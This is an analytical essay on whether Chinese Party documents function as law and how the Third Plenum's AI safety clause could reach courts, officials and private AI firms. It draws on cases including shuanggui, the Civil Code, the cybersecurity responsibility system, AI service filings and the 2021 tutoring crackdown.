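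The history of detention within the Party favours those who say Party documents are not law. For nearly thirty years, Party investigators could order members under suspicion to explain themselves at a designated time and place. This practice, known as *shuanggui*, amounted to detention without a statute. Lawyers objected that only the National People's Congress could authorise the state to take away someone's liberty. In 2018 the Congress passed a Supervision Law that replaced *shuanggui* with a statutory form of detention. It would not have needed to do so if Party regulations already counted as law.

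Scholars disagree about whether Party documents are law partly because they define law differently. Some define it by what a rule does, others by who made it and whom it can bind. An official has reason to use the first definition, because Party discipline and career concerns put strong pressure on him to obey a Party document whatever scholars call it. The second definition matters more to a company facing a fine.

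Zheng Zhihang argues in *党政体制塑造司法的机制研究* that the Party transmits "political potential energy" (政治势能) to the courts, which affects the legal basis judges choose. In his account, when a political idea does not fit the law's technical requirements, judges consider how much political weight is behind it and sometimes create a new rule to accommodate it. If he is right, a phrase that Xi has repeated for years could affect a judgment more than an obscure regulation that is formally more relevant, although this would be very hard to measure.

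### How Party policy becomes statute

A Party document usually gains legal force when the state writes its content into legislation. The Central Committee can propose a law directly. It drafts constitutional amendments and sends them to the National People's Congress as "suggestions", which the Congress adopts. For other major legislation, a Party group inside the Congress's Standing Committee reports to the Central Committee and asks it for instructions. Some statutes also give Party bodies a role, as the company law in force since July 2024 does inside firms.

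The Civil Code is a well-documented example of how a Party decision becomes law. The Central Committee called for the code in a decision of October 2014. The Politburo Standing Committee heard reports on the draft in June 2016, August 2018 and December 2019, and the National People's Congress passed it in May 2020. According to the official account, the leaders dealt with the general approach, the steps of the work, and the code's style and structure. The legislature's legal staff drafted the code with the Supreme People's Court, the chief prosecutor's office, the Ministry of Justice and two academic bodies.

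The Party leadership had therefore decided that there would be a code but left most of its requirements to lawyers. An AI law drafted in the same way would leave nearly everything to them, because the 2024 clause is so short. The Civil Code took more than five and a half years from the Central Committee's decision to the vote. At that pace, a law that began with the July 2024 clause would arrive in early 2030, just after the Decision's deadline. An AI law might take less time because it would be much shorter than a civil code, but the Civil Code's drafters had a clearer idea of what they were writing.

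### The uncertain status of joint documents

Documents issued jointly by Party and state bodies are harder to classify, because only the state issuer can make legislation. The clearest example is petitioning, the system through which citizens take complaints to government offices. A State Council regulation governed petitioning until 2022, when the State Council abolished that regulation and, jointly with the Party's Central Committee, issued a new one that the Politburo had approved. The new regulation covers the same complaints by the same citizens, most of whom are not Party members. Scholars disagree about whether it is state law, Party regulation or both.

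A legal problem would arise if a ministry wanted to impose an AI-related duty on companies based only on a joint opinion of the Central Committee and the State Council. Under article 91 of the Legislation Law, a State Council decision or order can provide the basis for such a duty. The ministry could argue that a joint opinion is sufficient because the State Council signed it. A company's lawyer could reply that an opinion is neither a decision nor an order, since China's rules on official documents list the three as separate types. The lawyer's argument fits the text better, but a judge might be reluctant to accept it because the Central Committee also signed the opinion.

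Fan Ying (2024) found in *论党政机关联合制定文件的司法适用* that judges use documents issued jointly by Party and government bodies. She argues that under existing rules, these joint documents can support a judge's reasoning, but only as a supplement to administrative norms. She divides them into those that give broad guidance and those that manage internal affairs, and finds that their roles differ considerably between administrative, civil and criminal cases. She wants official guidance on how judges should apply them, which suggests that judges are currently deciding this for themselves.

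### AI in the courts

It is unclear whether any Chinese court has cited a Party document on AI. The counts by the 2025 study, Yang and Wang all stop by 2019, five years before the Third Plenum clause. Later judgments are much harder to search, so few people outside the court system would know if a judge had cited the clause last year. According to Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments*, He Haibo calculated that courts published only 854 of more than 670,000 administrative judgments from 2022, about one in 800. In a leaked document, courts were asked to upload judgments made since January 2021 to an internal database closed to the public.

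The Party's views on AI have also reached judges through the Supreme People's Court, which announced its first policy document on disputes involving AI on 7 September 2026. According to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's AI Policy Document*, one impetus was Xi's guidance, including a remark that faster progress in AI requires prompter measures to stop it getting out of control. Another was that courts were receiving more AI cases and needed consistent guidance.

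The Court chose to issue an "opinion", which has no force of law, because its formal judicial interpretations are meant to last and take longer to draft. The drafters consulted lower courts, government departments, industry and experts, but not the general public. They left out the copyright status of AI-generated content and the fair use of training data because the Court had not reached a consensus on either. The provision on crimes committed with AI refers only to conduct that existing legislation already punishes. A judge in an AI case can therefore follow the opinion, and the Party policy behind it, while citing only statutes in the judgment.

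## Why do officials carry out a document that is not law?

A provincial Party secretary who does nothing about AI safety answers to his superiors in the Party, not to judges. The superiors who issue the documents also decide whether to promote him, move him sideways or investigate him. They can put pressure on him through appointments, scored evaluations, discipline, inspections, and requirements to study documents and report back. Some of these methods are much better than others at enforcing a clause as short as the one on AI.

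### Appointments

Under the slogan "the Party manages cadres" (officials and managers in public bodies), each Party committee controls the senior posts at the level below its own. Beijing picks provincial leaders, provinces pick city leaders, and so on down to the township. To fill a mayor's post, the province's organisation department draws up a list of candidates, asks their colleagues about them and checks their records, and the provincial Party committee chooses one. The city's people's congress then votes, and almost always elects the Party's candidate.

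A mayor who hopes to become a vice-governor therefore has to impress the provincial leaders. The Central Committee relied on this in its 2021 opinion on supervising top leaders, which held that supervision works best from the top down and that the chief at each level must closely supervise the chiefs below. The Committee also admitted that supervision of these chiefs was still a weak link, and that leaders at the same level find it hard to check one another. If a provincial secretary neglects AI safety, his own deputies are unlikely to correct him, so someone in Beijing has to notice while overseeing 31 provinces.

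### Targets and vetoes

Superiors send down far more documents than anyone can carry out, and officials judge which ones matter partly by the targets in their yearly evaluations.

Yuen Yuen Ang, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, gives the example of the State Council's 2011 decision to cap China's yearly water use at 670 billion cubic metres. Officials divided the cap into quotas by region, industry and product. Superiors counted compliance with the quotas in evaluations, so even local leaders who had never thought about water had a limit to meet.

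Officials gain or lose a few points on most targets. A small number of targets carry a "one-vote veto" (一票否决), which means that failing one cancels credit for everything else. For decades the best-known veto targets were birth control and social stability. Workplace safety also has a veto, and local leaders whom the Party holds responsible for an accident cannot receive honours or promotion for a set period.

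Under a measure that the Central Organization Department published in January 2020, provinces assess the Party secretaries of their cities every year, cities assess those of their counties, and counties assess those of their townships. Each secretary reports on his own work, and his superiors comment on it and grade it. The assessment covers how well he runs the Party's local branches, not AI, but a province could use the same procedure for any field. The Department warned against "formalism", the Party's word for going through the motions. A score for AI safety would be especially open to this, because a province can count inspections or meetings, but few provinces could measure whether the models that local companies build are safe.

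### Punishment

The Party's disciplinary regulations provide five penalties for members: a warning, a serious warning, removal from Party posts, probation within the Party, and expulsion. A leading official who refuses to carry out the Central Committee's major policies faces at least removal from Party posts. One who carries them out half-heartedly can be punished only if this has had a bad political effect or serious consequences. The penalty is usually a warning, but it is heavier if the case is serious. For AI safety, such effects are hard to show in a province where nothing has visibly gone wrong.

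The Party's separate accountability regulations, revised in 2019, deal with leaders who neglect their duties. They are partly meant to ensure that the Central Committee's major decisions are carried out, and they mainly target Party committees and their leading members. A Party organisation may have to write a self-examination, be publicly criticised or be reorganised. A leader may be criticised or formally admonished, lose his post or face the disciplinary penalties above. The Party's working organs can also hold people to account within their own fields, presumably including the CAC in its role as a Party office.

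A case from the Covid-19 pandemic shows that officials can be punished for poorly carrying out an instruction that has little legal form. Peking University's medical campus circulated the case to staff in 2021 as a lesson in discipline. On 18 October 2021, authorities in Beijing's Changping district issued a notice to check for people returning from Alxa League in Inner Mongolia. Three days later, a resident of Beiqijia town told her neighbourhood committee that she had been on a driving holiday there. The committee had not found her. Investigators concluded that the town's Party committee had failed to carry out its superiors' instructions effectively. They also blamed the district's market regulator, whose staff had inspected local pharmacies several times without noticing that one was not recording its customers properly. Ten officials, including the town's mayor, received sanctions ranging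 from a talking-to to a formal demerit.

In this case the investigators had a notice with a date, a specific task and an outbreak. It would be harder to show that an official had neglected the AI clause, because he has until 2029 to carry it out and no one has specified his task.

Harsh accountability can also make officials worse at their jobs. In a case from the same collection, a municipal supervision office phoned a town government in Hunan at 10.21 pm in January 2020 and found that the man on duty had diverted the line to his mobile. Investigators held both him and the leader on duty responsible. The scholar Wang Lifeng writes in *新时代党内问责体系的强化与完善* that accountability had been too broad in some places, excessive in others and missing elsewhere, and that the 2019 revision was meant to fix this. Ang notes that Xi's anti-corruption campaign made many officials prefer doing nothing to taking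 a risk. The pressure has not eased. In late 2026 the Central Committee promised "strict requirements throughout their career" for officials, according to AFP's *Chinese Communist Party Outlines Closer Scrutiny Of Officials* (2026). Frightened officials will carry out clear orders quickly, but they have little reason to volunteer for a task as poorly defined as overseeing AI.

### Inspection and study

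The Central Committee and the provinces also send inspection teams (巡视组) to the bodies beneath them. A team typically stays for weeks or months, collecting complaints, interviewing officials one at a time and reading the minutes of Party meetings. It then reports to the leaders who sent it and gives the inspected body a list of problems to correct. Cities, counties and universities run smaller inspections of their own subordinate units.

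Inspectors look for disloyalty, corruption and failures to carry out central policy. In March 2025 the inspection office at Shanghai International Studies University compiled study material for this work, including a piece by Li Xi, the head of the Party's discipline commission, whose title links inspection to the Third Plenum's reform programme. This is reasonable evidence that inspectors treat the Decision as part of their job, but it does not show that any of them has asked about AI.

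Studying a document is the most routine obligation and the easiest to check. A list for December 2024 from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, which trains engineers, shows what it involves. Every Party member there received a copy of the Decision, and every Party branch received the book of questions and answers. The month's reading also included the accountability regulations. All the university's Party members therefore had a copy of the AI clause less than five months after the plenum, though many may not have noticed it.

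Party organisations must also report upwards on how they have carried out central decisions. This produces minutes, reading lists and reports for inspectors to check. An official can produce all of these for the AI clause without changing anything about AI.

### From the plenum to the legislature

The National People's Congress is the best-documented example of how the Decision moved from the Party to the state. Formally, the Congress is the highest organ of state power and takes orders from no one. But like most state bodies, it contains a Party group, a small committee of senior members who answer to the Party leadership.

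NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024) follows what happened:

1. On 18 July 2024 the Central Committee adopted the Decision.
2. On 19 July the Party group of the Congress's Standing Committee met to study it. The group called it a "programmatic document" and told the legislature's staff to take "solid steps" on the legislative and oversight work it required.
3. On 21 July the public saw the text for the first time.
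4. At a press conference after the plenum, Shen Chunyao, who heads the Standing Committee's legal office, explained how the legislature would do the work. It would pass new laws where they were needed and amend or repeal old ones. Where officials lacked experience, it could authorise trials first.

The legislature's leaders were therefore organising the work two days before anyone outside could read the Decision.

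NPC Observer sorts the resulting tasks into reforms of the people's congresses, laws that the Central Committee named, and other reforms that would need some action by the legislature. The Central Committee named seven laws to enact or amend, including a Private Sector Promotion Law, a Finance Law and an environmental code, but none about AI. The AI clause must therefore belong to the last group. For most reforms in that group, NPC Observer expected the legislature either to pass general provisions and leave the details to other bodies, or to play no part.

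The legislature acted quickly on two laws the Decision named. It amended the Oversight Law, which governs how it supervises the government, in November 2024, and passed the Private Sector Promotion Law in April 2025. This speed is limited evidence of the Decision's power, because amendments to the Oversight Law were already before the legislature when the plenum met, and work on the private sector law had begun by February 2024. Xi had reportedly told the drafters to leave out reforms already under way, but they included these two, so the Central Committee was partly ordering what was about to happen anyway.

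Normally, a ministry's Party group or a provincial Party committee meets to study the text, then issues its own implementation document with a list assigning each task to a lead department. Departments add the tasks to their yearly work plans, and supervision offices follow up on late ones. Sometimes a ministry cites the Party's text when it addresses other bodies. In 2020 the Ministry of Public Security sent instructions on protecting computer networks to central ministries and centrally owned companies. In DigiChina's translation, *Guiding Opinions on Implementing the Cybersecurity Multi-Level Protection System* (2020), the ministry says its purpose is to implement the Cybersecurity Law and "the spirit of relevant Party Centre documents". It lists the Party documents before the law and doesn't name them in that statement.

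### The cybersecurity responsibility system

The existing system closest to AI safety is a set of measures that the Central Committee's General Office issued in 2017, the 党委（党组）网络安全工作责任制实施办法 (roughly, "implementing measures on Party committees' responsibility for cybersecurity"). The measures are a Party document addressed to Party committees and to the Party groups inside state bodies.

Harbin Engineering University's 2023 rules, which apply the measures on its campus, give the Party committee as a whole the main responsibility. The committee's secretary is the "first responsible person", and the leader in charge of cybersecurity is the "directly responsible person". Other leaders answer for the departments they supervise. At Xihua University, in Sichuan, the president and the Party secretary are both first responsible persons. Because senior leaders are responsible at both universities,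 the head of the IT department cannot take all the blame.

The measures list six specific failures, according to Mai's *How Xi Jinping looks to the Communist Party to plug cybersecurity gaps*. The first is failing to deal with or report in time an attack that spreads "reactionary messages" or rumours on an official website, a key news site or a major online platform. Others include attacks that take major websites down for more than six hours, and leaks of state secrets or of geographic or population data.

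Leaders face the penalties in the accountability and disciplinary regulations described above. Investigators are supposed to start with the person who made the mistake, then move up to the leader in charge of cybersecurity and, if necessary, the top leader. Leaders' careers can also suffer even when nothing has gone wrong. Xihua University, for example, makes cybersecurity assessment results an important part of its leaders' overall evaluation.

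These rules are much easier to enforce than the AI clause. An investigator can establish whether a website was down for six hours and who was Party secretary at the time.

The measures also show how lower bodies turn a Party document into rules of their own. After the General Office issued them, the Party group of the Ministry of Education wrote detailed rules for schools and universities, and education authorities in Jiangsu province wrote rules for assessing how well institutions complied. On 28 May 2024 a vocational college in Changzhou issued its own implementing measures, citing all three documents and the Cybersecurity Law, and the next day it issued rules for assessing its departments. The General Office had written for Party leaders, but the college put duties on all its staff and students, including teenagers, few of whom belong to the Party.

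This college took almost seven years to issue these rules, though it may have had earlier ones. Meanwhile, the state has written the Party's leadership of cybersecurity work into Article 3 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, which CSET has translated.

The measures cover AI security problems but mostly miss AI safety problems. Mai does not mention AI in describing the failures that count, but some AI incidents would still qualify. The measures could apply if a civil servant pasted a county's population register into a foreign chatbot, or if a hacker used AI to take over a news site. It is hard to see which failure would apply if a government's own chatbot began giving false medical advice with no hacker involved, or if a model from a developer in the province helped users make a weapon.

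It is uncertain whether any newer responsibility system names AI safety. The Party kept the 2017 measures out of public view for about four years, so a similar document on AI could exist that outsiders have not seen.

### What a responsibility system for AI would need

The AI clause does not assign responsibility to specific officials the way China's workplace safety rules do. Under the provisions on local leaders' responsibility for workplace safety, the heads of the local Party committee and the local government are both the "first responsible persons" for their area. Their deputies answer for safety in the sectors they manage. Any official in charge of an industry is also in charge of its safety, so an official who promotes chemical plants is also responsible for preventing explosions at them.

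The provisions also require leaders to treat safety as a red line and never pursue development at its expense. The Party's study guide on the Third Plenum takes almost the same position on AI, but a mayor's promotion depends on upholding it in workplace safety and not in AI.

The model would be difficult to apply to AI. An industrial accident happens in one place on a known date, and investigators can count the dead, whereas the harm from an AI model may be spread across the country and take months to notice. If a company in Hangzhou builds a chatbot that harms users in Chengdu, it is unclear which city's Party secretary should answer for it. The cybersecurity measures rest on two principles, that whoever is in charge is responsible and that each area looks after its own territory. The first would make Hangzhou responsible, because the developer is there, and the second could make either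 city responsible.

The Party has solved a comparable problem before. Pollution, like AI harms, crosses city limits and can take years to appear. At a plenum in November 2013, the Central Committee called for a system to hold officials responsible for life for environmental damage. The Central Organization Department and the Ministry of Supervision led the drafting, and eight other ministries and agencies took part. In August 2015, 21 months after the plenum, the two general offices issued the resulting rules and ordered every region and department to follow them, as the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2015) reported. At the same pace, a responsibility system based on the 2024 clause would have appeared in about April 2026.

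The comparison is not exact, because in 2013 the Central Committee asked specifically for officials to be held responsible, while in 2024 it asked only for oversight of AI. But the 2013 case shows that a single clause from a plenum can become a serious threat to officials' careers in under two years if the leadership wants it to.

### Clear and ambiguous instructions

Ang divides central directives into three kinds, named after colours. "Black" directives clearly state what officials can do, "red" ones clearly state what they cannot, and "grey" ones are ambiguous or encourage officials to experiment. Western scholars long thought that Beijing governs mostly through vague slogans and leaves local officials to work out the details, but Ang argues that this is only partly right.

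She illustrates black and grey directives with the history of rural factories. In 1979 the State Council neither endorsed nor banned collectively owned rural enterprises and told local governments to act according to local conditions. This was a grey directive. Some areas tried such enterprises cautiously and did well. By 1984 the leadership was convinced and issued a black directive in favour of them, and their number jumped. The 2011 cap on water use was a red directive.

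To test the idea, Ang collected 4,923 directives that the State Council and the Central Committee's General Office issued between 1978 and 2017. She drew up 184 keywords, such as "explore" for grey and "must not" for red, and used an algorithm to sort the documents by how often the words appeared. About 43 per cent were neutral, dealing with matters like meetings and new committees. Another 23 per cent were grey, 20 per cent black and 14 per cent red. Clear directives (black and red) outnumbered ambiguous ones (grey) by about three to two.

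The shares varied a lot by subject. Red directives were most common in public security, banking and land management. Grey ones were most common in "new industries", which included AI, e-commerce and ride-hailing, where they made up 59 per cent of directives. Under Xi, up to 2017, 71 per cent of directives on new industries were grey and none were red. Ang's data stop before the crackdown on technology companies that began in late 2020.

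Counting keywords is a crude way to measure clarity, and a long document can be strict in one paragraph and vague in the next. With other researchers, Ang has since tried a finer method. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus*, collected 337,056 central laws, regulations and rules from 1949 to March 2023 and split them into about 3.3 million paragraphs. Three trained coders labelled 6,000 paragraphs by hand, and a language model trained on their labels sorted the rest. They also added two categories:

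| Category | Message to officials | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Red | You cannot | Nobody may divert these subsidies |
| Yellow | You must | A target that counts in performance reviews |
| Black | You can | The government supports this kind of business |
| Charcoal | Do it, flexibly | Promote this technology through local trials |
| Grey | You may or may not | Relevant departments should weigh it up themselves |

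Charcoal dominated in digital transformation and in science and technology, scoring 0.91 out of 1 in each. This suggests that much of what Ang first counted as ambiguity about new industries was clear encouragement to experiment. The comparison is rough, though, because the two studies cover different documents and periods.

Neither dataset includes the AI safety clauses, which came later, but the coding rules can be applied to them. Coders judge whether the intention is clear, regardless of how clear the details are. The Third Plenum clause is therefore black, because the Central Committee clearly wants an oversight system, even if nobody knows what it will look like. The 2029 deadline moves the clause a little towards yellow, but that deadline applies to every reform in the Decision, and the clause has no target or performance review attached.

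Xi's request to the Politburo for monitoring and early warning is also closest to black. He wanted officials to "hasten" work on laws and norms. Coders look for that kind of urgency in yellow statements, but he again set no target. The Decision's instruction to handle development and security "properly" is grey. None of the leaders' main statements on AI safety since 2024 is red, because none clearly forbids officials to do anything.

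A directive that clearly endorses an action is useful to an official who already wants to take it. A city cyberspace office that wants a bigger budget for testing models can quote the Third Plenum, and no one will object. The directive has much less effect on an official who would rather not act, because it sets no target he could miss and no prohibition he could break. He will probably watch what his superiors do next. Some researchers argue that higher authorities in China often keep their orders ambiguous on purpose, and that local governments have to keep guessing what they want.

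A province could hold its own officials accountable for AI safety by adding it to their yearly evaluations, without waiting for Beijing or a law. But provincial leaders also answer to superiors who evaluate them, and they have little reason to set their mayors a target that Beijing has not set for them.

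## How do Party documents bind private AI firms?

A Party document usually affects a private AI company through officials, who can delay its products, call its founder in for a talk, invest in the company, buy from it, or encourage a Party branch among its staff. The founder depends on these officials, who have scorecards and superiors, although she has no scorecard from the province herself and no organisation department decides her next job.

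### Approvals

A company that offers a generative AI service, such as a chatbot, to the Chinese public must first complete a security assessment and a filing (备案). Interim measures that the CAC and six other state bodies issued in July 2023 set this requirement. The measures are a ministerial rule, so a court can apply them. The company tests its own model and sends the results to the provincial cyberspace office, along with its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office checks the material, may test the model itself, and passes the file to the CAC in Beijing. For the self-test, firms follow technical requirements from TC260, the national standards committee on cybersecurity. The 2024 requirements list 31 risks and ask for at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, with a refusal rate of 95 per cent or more. The CAC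 publishes the names of services that pass, and had accepted 302 by the end of 2024. Services that a company does not offer to the public, such as a model for its own engineers, are exempt.

Companies wait for the filing before opening a chatbot to the public. Baidu, the search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, when the authorities had cleared it and a few competitors.

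The filing also lets Party policy reach firms without new legislation. TC260's list of risks includes content that violates "core socialist values", a phrase the Party adopted at its 2012 congress. When the Party's position on a subject changes, the acceptable answer to a test question changes too, even if no rule is amended. The CAC could carry out part of the Third Plenum clause in the same way, by asking provincial offices to test models for dangerous capabilities. This would have little effect on developers that sell only to other businesses.

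A company that needs approvals also pays attention to texts with no legal standing. On 3 August 2021 *Economic Information Daily*, a newspaper run by Xinhua, described online games as "spiritual opium". Tencent, the largest Chinese games company, needs the press and publication regulator's approval for every new game. Tencent's shares fell by up to 10 per cent that day, and it announced shorter playing hours for children the same day, although no regulator had publicly ordered this. The regulator imposed a much stricter limit at the end of the month. It had approved no games since late July and did not start again until April 2022. The regulator never explained the pause, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a punishment, but a games company would have been unwise to assume it was not.

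### Summonses and phone calls

Chinese regulators often call company managers in for a talk, known as *yuetan* (约谈). The practice has some legal basis. Under the Cybersecurity Law, for example, authorities at provincial level or above can summon the head of a network operator if they find a significant security risk, and the operator must then fix the problem. But the regulator decides what to raise, and a talk imposes no penalty that the company could contest in court.

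The best-documented case is from 2021. On 10 April the market regulator fined the e-commerce company Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its dominant position. Three days later the same regulator, the CAC and the tax administration called in 34 internet platforms, including Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu. They gave the companies a month to inspect themselves and correct any violations and told them to promise publicly to obey the law. The market regulator published the promises over the next few days. Formally, the officials had asked only for compliance with existing statutes, but several of the promises detailed how the company would treat merchants and users.

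The 34 firms had just seen Alibaba fined, so it is hard to separate the effect of the talk from that of the fine. Summonses mostly work like this. The CAC also uses them in its campaigns, which are time-limited enforcement drives against one problem.

Phone calls and private meetings are much harder to study because neither side normally publishes anything, and outsiders learn about them mainly from employees who talk to journalists anonymously. These reports are probably better evidence that a call took place than of exactly what the official said, since a manager who relays an instruction to colleagues may make it sound stricter or looser than it was.

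### State customers, investors and subsidies

Many Chinese AI companies also need the state's money. In March 2025 the AI developer Zhipu raised more than a billion yuan from investors linked to the city of Hangzhou, and state-backed investors in Zhuhai and Chengdu soon added several hundred million more. Cities also subsidise computing power. In July 2025 Shanghai announced vouchers worth 600 million yuan to cover part of companies' computing costs.

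An investor can ask a firm for things that a regulator cannot. In 2022 Weng Jieming, a deputy head of SASAC, the agency that owns the central government's companies, told state-owned firms how to handle Party work when they mix state and private capital. According to People's Daily Online's *国资委* (2022), he said that Party building must follow "wherever state capital goes" and that setting up a Party organisation was a necessary precondition for such deals. Where the state holds only a minority stake, he said, the state investor should push the company to set one up promptly.

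Weng was telling state-owned companies what they should push for, so a private firm that takes their money has a duty only if it accepts one in the investment contract. A start-up with several offers can choose another investor, but one running out of cash will probably accept, particularly since a Party branch is a small burden.

A small shareholding can bring a seat on a private firm's board. In April 2021 a company with links to the CAC bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary, which holds licences for its Chinese services. The deal included the right to name one of three directors, and a CAC official, Wu Shugang, took the seat. Company registration records show the stake and the appointment, but not how Wu voted or whether he ever had to vote against anything.

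State customers have the simplest form of influence, because they can write conditions into a contract. Since the end of 2023, the finance and industry ministries have used procurement standards to tell government bodies to ask for processors and operating systems that pass a state security evaluation. A manufacturer can ignore the evaluation and sell to someone else, but that option is of little use to a company whose main customers are city governments.

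### Party organisations inside firms

Article 30 of the Party's constitution requires an enterprise with three or more Party members to set up a Party organisation. China has about 100 million members, so most AI companies of any size probably have at least three. The Central Organization Department counted 73 per cent of private enterprises as having Party organisations at the end of 2017. Small companies can share a branch, so this figure does not show how many have an active one.

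The Party constitution gives Party organisations different jobs in state-owned and private companies. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee sets the direction and discusses and decides major matters. In a private company, the Party branch carries out the Party's policies, guides and supervises the company in obeying the law, leads the trade union and looks after the interests of everyone involved. It has no right to decide business questions.

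The Company Law that took effect on 1 July 2024 kept this distinction between private and state firms. Article 18 requires every company, including private ones, to provide the necessary conditions for Party activities, such as a room and time, as earlier versions of the law did. The new article 170 gives the Party organisation a leading role in companies that the state wholly owns or controls, and has it study and discuss major business decisions. Zeng (2026), in *From Party Policy to Law*, calls this change a milestone because it turned an internal Party policy into national law. She also argues, partly from interviews with lawyers in 2020 and 2021, that Party organisations had already replaced boards as the highest decision-making bodies in state-owned firms. Minority shareholders in these firms find it much harder to hold a full-time deputy Party secretary to account than a director,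 because the secretary owes the company no directors' duties and may hold no position in it.

None of this applies to private AI developers by statute, but a private company can add clauses on the Party's role to its charter, and some have. In *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021), Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt examined the charters of listed Chinese companies between 2015 and 2018, when the Party was telling state-owned enterprises to add such clauses. About 90 per cent of the state-owned firms did so, as did about 6 per cent of the private firms, which were under no obligation. Private firms with political connections were more likely to add them.

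Lin and Milhaupt read the model clauses for state-owned firms as effectively placing the Party's decision-making rights above the board's. But the clauses that companies adopted varied a great deal, and private firms tended to choose symbolic ones. A clause about the Party could mean that a Party committee runs the company, or it could be an easy way for the owners to show loyalty, and outsiders would struggle to tell which by reading the charter. For private firms, a show of loyalty seems the better explanation, because an owner who had handed control to a Party committee would have had reason to choose the stronger clauses.

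ByteDance is an example from outside the sample. In April 2018 the broadcasting regulator ordered it to shut down Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke app. The next day its founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology in which he promised the regulator that ByteDance would strengthen Party building and increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The extra 4,000 reviewers would have changed what users saw whether or not ByteDance had a Party branch.

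Official guidance is also gentler on private companies than on state-owned ones. In May 2025 the two general offices issued a joint opinion on modern enterprise systems. According to Xinhua's *以企业制度创新推动高质量发展* (2025), an interview with the officials responsible, all the central state-owned groups had already written Party building into their charters. For private firms, the official business federation offered training for entrepreneurs and was writing a guide for the companies on its executive committee. In September 2026 the United Front Work Department, which manages the Party's relations with people outside it, promised five years of publicity about private firms that carry out the national plan well, according to *中央统战部* (2026) in the Singapore newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao*. Its deputy head spoke about industrial strength, jobs and charity.

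### What the Fifth Plenum asked for

The CPC Central Committee adopted a resolution on how the Party governs itself at its fifth plenum on 29 October 2026, and published it on 1 November. The Committee took up private companies again in a clause in the part about building the Party in "emerging fields". The table follows the account in *Lianhe Zaobao*'s *中共拟建立互联网企业党组织提级管理机制* (2026).

| Kind of firm | What the Central Committee wants |
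|---|---|
| Private | Consolidate and improve Party building |
| Mixed state and private ownership | Advance Party building by category |
| Platforms and technology innovators | Strengthen Party building |
| Internet companies | Create a mechanism for moving their Party organisations under higher-level management, and for adjusting which ones |

The last row is the most concrete. A company's Party branch normally answers to a local Party body, perhaps one in its district, whose staff may know little about a company with tens of thousands of employees. Beijing has already moved the Party organisations of seven leading internet firms, including the retailer JD and the delivery company Meituan, under the direct management of a city committee for internet enterprises. The Central Committee wants a standing mechanism for such transfers. If a large AI developer's Party organisation were transferred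 this way, its Party secretary would report to people with easier access to the city's leaders, which could help the company as well as constrain it.

The requirements in the other rows mostly expand what already exists. At a press conference on 30 October, Huang Jianfa, a deputy head of the Organization Department, said that the Party would extend its organisations and activities in "new economic organisations", according to *Lianhe Zaobao*'s *五中全会《决定》* (2026). Xinhua's *ÇKP, yeni sektörlerde Parti yapılanmasını 84 milyon çalışan için güçlendirecek* explains that the term covers private companies and companies in emerging fields. AI developers fit both descriptions.

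Press accounts differ on whether private companies will have to change their charters, and the claim that they will is doubtful. 최헌규 (2026), relaying a *South China Morning Post* report for the Korean news agency Newspim, wrote that private and mixed-ownership firms must reflect Party building in their charters and management. This would extend to private firms a practice that Lin and Milhaupt saw in state-owned ones. *Lianhe Zaobao*'s account stays closer to the Chinese wording and does not mention charters. It reports a call to combine Party building with production, innovation, social services and local governance, which a company could meet by having its Party members volunteer for a difficult project.

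The Central Committee told industry regulators and local authorities to take responsibility for Party building in emerging fields and asked for a better "responsibility system" there. The Third Plenum clause on AI safety includes no such system, so officials have clearer orders to ensure that an AI company has a functioning Party branch than that its models are safe.

Other parts of the resolution add pressure. Huang said Party secretaries' work on local branches will still count in their assessments. The Central Committee also wants closer tracking of how its major decisions are carried out, and supervision that catches weak or distorted implementation, according to the Chinese text in HK01's *五中全會《決定》全文公布* (2026). In principle, those decisions include the AI clause.

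Two weeks later the leadership published an instruction from Xi about state-owned enterprises. Xinhua's *Xi stresses persevering with full, rigorous Party self-governance in state-owned enterprises* (2026) describes the purpose of Party work in these companies as helping them and state capital "get stronger, do better, and grow bigger". The Party has a much more direct interest in how a company is run when the state owns it.

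### Private tutoring, July 2021

A joint document can do far more than encourage Party branches. On 24 July 2021 the Central Committee's and State Council's general offices published an opinion on reducing the burden of homework and private tutoring on schoolchildren, which Chinese people call "double reduction" (双减). By then private tutoring was a huge industry, with several companies listed in New York. The opinion covered children in compulsory education, roughly from six to fifteen. Its main clauses on tutoring in school subjects were:

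- **Licences.** Local authorities may not approve any new tutoring companies, and existing ones must register again as non-profit organisations.
- **Capital.** Tutoring companies may not list on a stock exchange or raise money there. Listed companies may not buy them or invest in them with money raised on the stock market.
- **Foreign investors.** They may not own shares or take control, including through variable interest entities, the contractual arrangements that let Chinese companies list abroad.
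- **Hours.** No tutoring at weekends, on public holidays or in the school holidays.

The general offices called for results within one year and significant results within three. They named nine cities for trials, assigned tasks to government departments, and threatened to punish officials who failed. In Ang's terms the document was a red directive, and its wording was about as clear as Chinese policy documents get.

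On 23 July, investors reacted to a version of the text circulating online before its official release, and shares in TAL Education fell by 71 per cent in New York, Gaotu by 63 per cent and New Oriental by 54 per cent. In November all three companies announced that they would stop tutoring this age group in school subjects by the end of the year. New Oriental had earned more than half of its revenue from this tutoring. Its founder, Yu Minhong, wrote in January 2022 that the company had lost 90 per cent of its market value and 80 per cent of its revenue and had dismissed 60,000 people. By February, according to the Ministry of Education, the number of companies teaching school subjects in person had dropped from about 124,000 to 9,728.

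The ministry's rule on penalties for illegal tutoring took effect only in October 2023, more than two years after the opinion. The industry had almost disappeared by then.

The opinion told officials to use powers they mostly already had, so the tutoring companies' compliance does not show that they obeyed it because it was a Party document. Tutoring schools needed licences before 2021, and education departments could refuse them. In September 2021 the ministry and other bodies told existing companies to stop enrolling children and taking fees until they had registered again. The market regulator had fined 15 tutoring companies 36.5 million yuan in June, mostly for false advertising and misleading prices, so they knew it was watching them. The clause on foreign ownership, however, went beyond restricting licences and targeted a structure the authorities had tolerated for years. Courts cannot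 review a joint document of this kind, and none of the three large companies is known to have tried to challenge it.

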